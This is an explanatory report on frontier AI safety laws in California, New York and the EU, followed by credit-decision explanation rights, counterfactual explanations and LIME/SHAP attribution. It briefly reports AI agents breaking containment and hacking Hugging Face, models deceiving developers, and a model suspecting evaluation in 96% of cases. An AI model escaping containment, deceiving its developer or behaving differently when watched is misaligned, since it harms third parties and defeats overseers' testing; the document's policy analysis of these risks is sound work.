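New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a yearly independent audit, a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section protecting employees and contractors who report dangers. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.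 The amended law closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York is still stricter about incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened, so they can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

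A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires these developers to tell the office who owns them, and says the office may consider further reporting and publication requirements. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. New York could therefore restore some of what the amendments removed, at least on disclosure, without a new statute.

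### Article 55 and the EU's safety code

The EU sets its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that level, and the developer's revenue makes no difference. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

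A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework, and is honest about it, complies with SB 53. In Europe, the same developer could be in breach of Article 55, which requires developers to reduce risks as well as disclose them.

The safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives the details. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They write a framework, set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They normally have to involve independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. In 2025, xAI signed only this chapter and Meta signed none of the code, but Article 55 binds both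 companies.

The AI Office receives the full documents, and signatories publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. California requires more public disclosure. Developers there must publish their frameworks and release reports, apart from redactions, and they use confidential channels for reports about incidents and the internal use of models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and code |
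|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Published | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Summaries, where they help with the risks |
| Sent to the regulator | Incidents; risks from internal use | Same, plus details of ownership | Full framework and model reports; incidents |
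| Deadline after an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Employees who speak up | Special protection for risk staff; general law for others | No protection in the Act itself | EU Whistleblower Directive, which also covers contractors and former staff |
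| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Penalties for the largest companies differ widely between jurisdictions. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in the EU.

### What has happened under these laws

Publishing frameworks was not a big change for most large developers. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that this was already industry practice among the major companies, though not all reported consistently. Anthropic published a framework written for the new law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into obligations the state can monitor and enforce.

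Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that after OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The law's wording excludes most near misses. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, which a break-in at a software company is unlikely to do. The clause on deception requires no injury, but it covers only cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes, and the same reasoning seems to apply to AI.

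Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In it, he asked state officials to advise on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition, among other changes.

It is too early to judge the laws by the number of reports. California's first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under Article 55 only since August 2026.

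### The case for starting with disclosure

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to resolve this. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The government checks what they say, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request.

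The disclosure requirement adds little work, because a developer can put the required information in a model card that it would have published anyway. It also makes safety commitments binding. In California, a company that quietly drops a commitment now risks a penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked little more than bad publicity. It can still change its framework if it does so openly and gives reasons.

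The Hugging Face hack supports this case only in part. Because SB 53 had a written threshold, its gap was easy to see, and the governor ordered a review within days of Pho's article. But OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the hack, so the evidence that prompted the review did not come from the law's reporting system. Disclosure can inform later rules only if reporting duties are broad enough to catch events that legislators did not foresee. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be final. They want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models.

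### What disclosure leaves to the developer

Under SB 53, the state holds companies to standards they write themselves. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for three weeks, and another says it will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the tests to release a model sooner, only the first violates the law, which gives companies a reason to promise little. New York's version requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which may help somewhat.

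It is also unclear who would catch the first developer. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. ARI seems closer to the truth, because SB 53 gives officials reports to read and the attorney general grounds to sue, but gives neither the right to test a model. That makes the narrow protection for employees a more serious problem, since they are the most likely to know that a report is false.

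An accurate report doesn't prevent a dangerous release. SB 53 lets a developer publish the report on the day the model comes out. If the report describes a serious risk but the developer's framework still allows release, nobody can use the law to block it. The original RAISE Act would have prohibited some such releases. The EU's code asks signatories not to go ahead unless the risk is acceptable under their own criteria, and the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

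Honest test results may also reveal less than they seem to, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### Proposals for outside testing and powers to intervene

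California may soon go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that Newsom ordered and the state released on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers instead of leaving this to the companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

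These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so they will need support from the legislature and a new governor. They also depend on testers that do not exist yet. Newsom signed a law in September that lets the state certify independent verification organisations, but officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants.

In Congress, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand before a release:

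- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

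A requirement to undergo testing might also be easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish, because it mainly regulates conduct rather than speech. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to xAI's compelled-speech argument than California's training-data law is, because it requires developers to disclose their judgment of a risk as well as facts.

Some of the pressure for stricter rules comes from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the legislation would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

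David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for instance by supporting tests that only established companies can afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could easily pay for outside testing and would probably have some influence over the tests. But the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and a revenue threshold like SB 53's would exempt most newcomers from the rules. Sacks's criticism applies more strongly to California's recommendation of baseline standards for every AI developer, unless those standards are much lighter for small companies.

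## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

When the bank refuses the baker a loan, it could give her two kinds of explanation. A general explanation describes how the system works for everyone: what data the model uses, how it weighs them, and what the loan officer does with the score. An individual explanation gives the reasons for her own result. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale call these "model-centric" and "subject-centric" explanations in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). A journalist could use the general explanation to criticise the bank's lending policy, but the baker could read all of it and still not know why the bank refused her. A summary of training data or a safety framework wouldn't explain her refusal either.

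### One refusal with two true explanations

Suppose the model uses a very simple formula:

score = income in thousands − 10 × number of missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 40. The baker earns 45,000 a year and has two missed payments on record, so she scores 45 − 20 = 25, and the bank refuses her.

The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned 60,000, since 60 − 20 = 40, or that she would have got it with no missed payments, since her score would then be 45. The formula doesn't single out either of these as the real reason.

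But the choice matters a great deal to her. If both missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, only the explanation about payments will lead her to check the record and get the loan. If the missed payments are hers, she cannot undo them, and the only thing she can change is her income, though a rise of a third is hard to get. A bank that wants to avoid complaints about its records has a reason to explain the refusal by her income.

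### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions if they ask for it.

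Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, which is not binding. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that Article 15 guarantees only general information about how a system works.

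The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that people in this position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

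By that standard, both "earn 60,000" and "have no missed payments" look acceptable. The Court did not specify which variation a company must describe.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company which thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation, case by case. Member states cannot make a blanket rule excluding such information from disclosure. The authority or court therefore decides what to disclose, rather than the company that benefits from secrecy, but only if the person complains.

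Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without real human involvement, but the bank can't avoid it just by having an officer approve each refusal. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies if the officer nearly always follows the model, but probably not if the officer weighs the score among other evidence.

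Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes certain decisions about them "on the basis of" the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

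Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it gives no right to a correction or a new decision. In lending, it will matter in practice only from December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply to credit scoring, and models already on the market by then can stay exempt. The €15 million fine in Article 99 does not cover breaches of Article 86, so penalties depend on national law.

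### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The duty is the same whether an officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision. Applicants can sue over violations.

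The reasons can still lack detail. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the same commentary. The baker's notice could read "income; missed payments" without giving the amounts or the pass mark.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to identify the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The two methods can identify different reasons because the averages can differ. For example, people who barely pass might earn 50,000 and have one missed payment on average, while all applicants average 70,000 and 1.5 missed payments.

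| Comparison group | Baker's shortfall on income | Baker's shortfall on missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who barely passed | 5 points | 10 points | Missed payments |
| All applicants | 25 points | 5 points | Income |

If the model used only two factors, the lender would probably list both, but with a hundred factors, the method could determine whether the notice mentions the missed payments.

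### Colorado and California compared

Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's regulations on automated decisions both apply from 1 January 2027 and cover more than credit decisions. Colorado's 2024 law relied partly on duties that companies would perform before anyone complained. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026), the new act drops impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, so applicants now depend mainly on notice, disclosure and review. The table draws on Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two states.

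| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The output "materially influences" the decision | The output "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| Outcomes | Refusals, and much worse prices or terms | Provision or denial of a service |
| Before use | A prominent public notice is enough | Detailed notice when or before the business collects the data |
| After a refusal | Account within 30 days, without a request | Account of how the tool used the person's data, on request |
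| Correction | Factual errors in the data, but not scores, predictions or opinions | No specific right, though state privacy law has a general one |
| Human review | On request, if commercially reasonable | An appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out |
| Opt-out | None | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or another exception applies |

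California gives people more information before a decision than Colorado does. In its notice, the business must state which categories of personal information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor, what any human does, and how it will decide about people who opt out. In principle, the baker could read this and choose a human decision from the start. In Colorado, she learns beforehand only that the bank uses such a tool and how to find out more. If the bank refuses her, however, she receives Colorado's explanation without having to ask.

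California's rules cover fewer loans than it appears from the table. The state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a bank collects for a household loan. Job applicants are more likely to benefit from the rules. However, a business doesn't have to let them opt out of a tool it uses only to assess whether they can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

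### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

Under Colorado's act, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A loan applicant can hardly prove that a score affected the outcome, because she cannot see what the loan officer would have done without it. Under the attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October, an output is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The bank can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information.

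In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. He has a point about the evidence. If a model and an officer each refuse 30% of applicants and the officer never looks at the score, they will still agree in 58% of cases by chance. They will agree more often if both are good at predicting who will repay.

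But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the bank has the records. An officer who assessed the application independently can write down how. The presumption means some paperwork for the bank, but without it a bank could avoid the act by insisting that its officers always make up their own minds. Crenshaw also worries that the presumption weakens the incentive to have humans review decisions, but that seems true only of reviews that leave no record.

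### What Colorado applicants will learn

The act itself does not clearly entitle anyone to reasons. It requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the tool played, so a bank might try to comply by writing that it refused the loan and that a scoring model contributed. The draft rules that the attorney general published in August fill the gap. Under Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer must:

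- state the principal reasons specifically, without falling back on "internal standards"
- disclose any score or profile that was a principal reason, and the personal data behind it
- identify any inference that counted against the person, such as a guess about her social class from her address and job history
- name any fact that led to automatic refusal
- say if the problem was missing information, and what information it needs

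A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision violates the act. This requirement could influence which models banks buy, even if no applicant reads the explanation. It does not settle whether the reasons that software extracts from a complex model are the true ones.

The August draft would do less for the baker. The act lets a lender use its federal notice for both purposes, and under the draft, if that notice meets the federal standard on reasons, the lender need only add the information Colorado requires about the tool and her rights. The stricter rules on scores and inferences would therefore not apply to most refused loans. They would apply to a bank that used a model to send a customer's debt to collections without a federal notice, or to a landlord who charged a larger deposit because of a risk score.

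Even where the stricter rules apply, the draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. It does not clearly require the deployer to reveal the pass mark. Someone told that she scored 25 because of her income and missed payments would still not know whether she fell short by one point or fifteen.

Colorado also lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done so. The deployer therefore decides first what counts as a trade secret, unlike under the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

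### Correcting the data and asking for a person

In Colorado, the baker can challenge a wrong record, but not the score the model computed from it. If one of her two missed payments is an error, correcting it raises her score to 35, and the bank can still refuse her. If both are errors, correcting them raises her score to 45. She must also ask the bank to reconsider, because a corrected record does not by itself reverse the decision.

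Someone who wants to fix an error needs to know where it came from. The October draft would make deployers name each source of personal data, including data brokers and the brokers' own sources. Crenshaw says large companies cannot trace every item and should have to name only categories of sources, or at most the firm that supplied the data to them directly. Tracing is a real burden, but a category such as "consumer reporting agencies" would not tell the baker whom to write to. If the bank corrects only its own copy, the next lender will get the same error.

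Under the act, a human reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and understand the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer must not simply default to the system's answer. The standard is demanding, but it applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the bank will argue that an hour of an officer's time is unreasonable for a small loan. EPIC, a privacy group that commented on the draft with two other consumer organisations, warned at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

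### Whether Colorado can enforce its law in January

As of early December 2026, the attorney general appears not to have published the final rules, so banks may have only days to study them before the act applies.

The court order in xAI's lawsuit makes penalties unlikely at first, but how long it will protect companies depends on when xAI must ask for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to ask, and accounts differ on when that period starts. Chambers counts it from the final rules, while HR Dive (2026) reports that it starts when either new rules or a replacement law is adopted. Colorado's governor signed the replacement law on 14 May, so by HR Dive's account the period ended in June.

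Alongside the October draft, the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replies that this statement is not binding. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, leaves office in January, and his successor could enforce more strictly.

### Counterfactual explanations

"You would have got the loan if you earned 60,000" is a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a change that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues for using such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change in future. A counterfactual can do this without revealing the model's formula, so it works for models too complex to describe and exposes fewer trade secrets. The applicant also doesn't need to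 know statistics to understand it.

To choose among the possible counterfactuals, they propose searching for the smallest change that reverses the result. This requires a way to compare a change in income with a change in missed payments. They divide each change by how much that factor typically varies in the data and add the results. For the loan, the distance is

d = (change in income ÷ typical variation in income) + (change in missed payments ÷ typical variation in missed payments)

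Suppose the number of missed payments typically varies by 1 among a bank's customers, and income by 12,000. "Earn 60,000" then has a distance of 15,000 ÷ 12,000 = 1.25 and "no missed payments" a distance of 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so the method selects income. At a bank where incomes typically vary by only 4,000, the distance for income is 15,000 ÷ 4,000 = 3.75, so the method selects missed payments. The smallest change in this sense depends on the other customers, even when the baker and the formula stay the same, and it may not be the easiest change for her.

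Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticise this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). A change in the data may not match anything a person can do, and one action can change several factors at once. If the baker takes a better-paid job, she may lose points in a more realistic model because she has only just started it. The lender cannot judge which changes would be easy for her without knowing a lot about her life, and if it decides on her behalf, it gains power over her.

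Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which leaves the lender less power to choose what they see. The baker's bank could list three: earn 60,000, earn 50,000 with one missed payment, or have no missed payments. A model with dozens of factors might have thousands, so someone would still have to choose which ones to list. A legislature could require lenders to mention first any recorded fact whose correction would reverse the decision. In the baker's case, the bank would then have to mention the missed payments, even if it preferred to give a different counterfactual.

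A counterfactual can also become outdated, because it describes the model the bank used when it refused her, and none of these laws requires the bank to keep using that model. If she raises her income to 60,000 over two years and the bank has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 50, it can refuse her again.

### Whether people understand explanations and act on them

The argument from requirements to trust assumes that people understand a disclosure (its second premise) and can act on it (its third). Individual explanations satisfy the second premise better than most disclosures, because "you have two missed payments" is easy to understand. But the baker could understand an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the bank tells her only to earn more, she may believe that her payment record is fine.

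Experiments have mostly measured how explanations make people feel. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a scenario about loan approval. Explanations made participants think the process informed people better, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. But participants had no loan of their own at stake. An explanation that makes a wrong refusal seem fair might discourage someone from contesting it.

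There is little direct evidence on whether people who receive explanations of algorithmic decisions contest them more often or more successfully. American health insurance offers indirect evidence, because insurers must give reasons for denying a claim and tell the patient how to appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. Patients therefore won appeals on at most four of every 1,000 denied claims. Many claims are too small to be worth the trouble, and the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, but the figures still show that a stated reason and a right to appeal don't lead most patients to appeal.

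People do better when they can see the data and have some help. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people go through their credit reports by telephone with an assistant who knew what to look for. About a quarter disputed an error that could affect their credit, and roughly four in five of those people got a correction. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category. People without such help may correct fewer errors.

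Edwards and Veale predicted much of this. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people rights that most lack the time, money or expertise to use. It resembles the older practice of protecting privacy by asking people to consent to terms that few of them read. They also object that an individual explanation cannot reveal a pattern across a group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, warned in 2021 that matching records by name alone was likely to cause more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, among whom surnames vary less. If a hundred applicants were matched to other people's missed payments, each could be told truthfully that missed payments led to the decision, and each could believe the mix-up was a one-off. Only someone with all the files could see that the matching method was at fault.

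Colorado's August draft allows but does not require deployers to tell people how their result compares with other people's, for instance by giving the share of applicants who received each common output. Figures that combine everyone's results would not show whether one group fared worse than another.

The objection is a stronger argument against relying on explanations alone than against having them. The person who went to court over a phone contract worth €10 a month won a ruling that protects everyone in the EU, and the GDPR allows nonprofits to bring complaints for people who lack the means to do so themselves. Individual complaints can also give a regulator the first sign of a wider problem. But explanations are a poor substitute for the duties that Colorado dropped, which would have required companies to look for errors and patterns across groups without waiting for an applicant to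 notice them.

### Whether applicants will game the criteria

Lenders often object that disclosed criteria invite manipulation. If the baker knows that she needs an income of 60,000, she might exaggerate her earnings. Crenshaw fears that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. This would be easy for a formula as simple as the bank's, since three applicants with different incomes and payment records could compare their scores and calculate the weights with school algebra. Approximating a model with hundreds of interacting factors would require far more scores, but a firm that collected them from thousands of customers might manage it.

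People adjust their behaviour to criteria they know. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this in Kenya with an app that paid participants according to how an algorithm classified their phone use. Participants changed their phone use to earn more. When they knew the rules, an algorithm that allowed for such changes made better decisions than a standard one.

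Changed behaviour is not always a problem. An applicant who starts paying her bills on time because she has learned that lenders care about it becomes a better borrower. If she invents a payslip instead, the bank can check her income with her employer or the tax authorities. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, has long told the public that payment history accounts for about 35% of a score and debts for about 30%, and lenders still use its scores.

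The objection is strongest for factors that predict repayment without causing it. Tobias Berg and colleagues found in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020) that customers' device types and email providers helped predict whether they would pay a German online retailer. Customers who learned this could easily open a new email account without becoming any more likely to pay. A lender that had to disclose such factors might have to drop them and would then predict defaults less accurately, which could mean higher interest rates or fewer loans. But an applicant refused because of her email provider learns nothing about how to become a better borrower, and she may reasonably object to being judged on it at all.

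## Whether the model itself can be understood

A bank officer can work out the reasons for a refusal letter by hand if the bank's formula has two factors. If its model combines hundreds of factors, the bank usually needs a second piece of software to find out which ones led to the refusal, and the letter can be no more accurate than that software.

Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules or a one-page scoring table, are simple enough for a person to follow from input to result. For a more complex model, a developer can generate a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method after the model has produced its output. Researchers also search neural networks for internal patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, and trace how these lead to an answer. A bank can buy a simple model or explanation software today, but inspecting a network's internals is still mostly research.

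### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, developers must make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the measures that help people oversee it. Developers need to include information that helps explain or interpret an output only "where applicable", and figures on how well the system works for particular groups only "when appropriate". The article requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", meaning enough for the developer and deployer to meet their other duties, but sets no minimum.

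The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The wording is loose here too, since the duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and for interpretation the article refers to the tools and methods "available". It does not clearly require better tools if the available ones are poor.

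The supplier of the bank's lending model could therefore try to comply by selling a one-page scoring table, or a complex model with a chart of the main factors for each applicant. It might even sell a complex model with only accuracy figures and a guide to the scores, so that an officer could interpret the baker's result as "about one in five such borrowers default" without knowing why she got it. Neither article plainly rules this out. The wording is vague because it has to cover credit scores, medical devices and border checks, and a prescribed method would soon be out of date. But if the supplier and the regulator disagree about how much is enough, they have no written rule to settle it.

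*Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, treats explainability techniques as one way to meet the duty. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. It lists seven for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. It classes all seven as controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, rather than tests. An assessor could tick off all seven without finding out whether the bank's officers can tell a good score from a bad one.

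### How LIME and SHAP work

Feature attribution is a common kind of post-hoc explanation. It estimates how much each input, or feature, contributed to an output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It approximates a complex model in the neighbourhood of one case. For the baker, it would work like this:

1. The software makes thousands of altered copies of her application, some with a little more income, some with one missed payment fewer.
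2. It runs the bank's model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble her real application.
4. It fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, to the scores.
5. It reports the weights in that formula as the explanation.

The result might be that each missed payment lowers the score by eight points for applications like hers. LIME only requires running the model, so it works even if the supplier keeps the design secret. But the weights depend on how the software alters the copies and how close a copy must be to the original to count.

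SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the bank now uses a complex model with three features: income, missed payments and years in business. The pass mark is 50. The average applicant scores 60, and the baker scores 30. SHAP divides this 30-point gap among the three features.

To do this, the software needs to know what the model would predict from only some of the facts. It fixes those facts at the baker's values, fills in the rest from other applicants' records, and averages the scores. Suppose the averages are:

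- none of her facts: 60
- income only: 55
- missed payments only: 50
- years in business only: 57
- income and missed payments: 37
- income and years in business: 52
- missed payments and years in business: 43
- all three: 30

The software then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the score. In the first row of the table, her income lowers the score from 60 to 55, her missed payments lower it to 37, and her years in business lower it to 30.

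| Order in which the facts are added | Income | Missed payments | Years in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payments, years | −5 | −18 | −7 |
| Income, years, payments | −5 | −22 | −3 |
| Payments, income, years | −13 | −10 | −7 |
| Payments, years, income | −13 | −10 | −7 |
| Years, income, payments | −5 | −22 | −3 |
| Years, payments, income | −13 | −14 | −3 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−9** | **−16** | **−5** |

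The three averages add up to −30, the whole gap. The order matters because, in this model, a low income counts more heavily against someone who has also missed payments, and averaging over all orders splits that joint effect evenly. The number of combinations of facts to evaluate rises from eight with three features to more than a billion with 30, so the software usually has to estimate the values or use the structure of a particular type of model.

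SHAP values are easy to misread. Someone with the baker's income and years in business but other applicants' payment records would score 52 on average, enough for a loan. If she reads the SHAP value of −16 as the full drop caused by her missed payments, she will expect a score of only 46 without them, which would still mean a refusal. The SHAP value understates the drop because it attributes part of it to her income. To learn what would have changed the decision, she needs a counterfactual explanation.

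### Faithfulness and disagreement

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output. An explanation can match a model's results without being faithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Rudin, gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the first quite accurately using race. The resulting "explanation" would be that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is Black, although it never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's journalists built a simple model of COMPAS scores that depended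 on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). On data that included loan applicants and criminal defendants, the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature counted for or against someone. Data scientists told the researchers that they met such conflicts in their own work and mostly settled them by rules of thumb or by using a favourite method.

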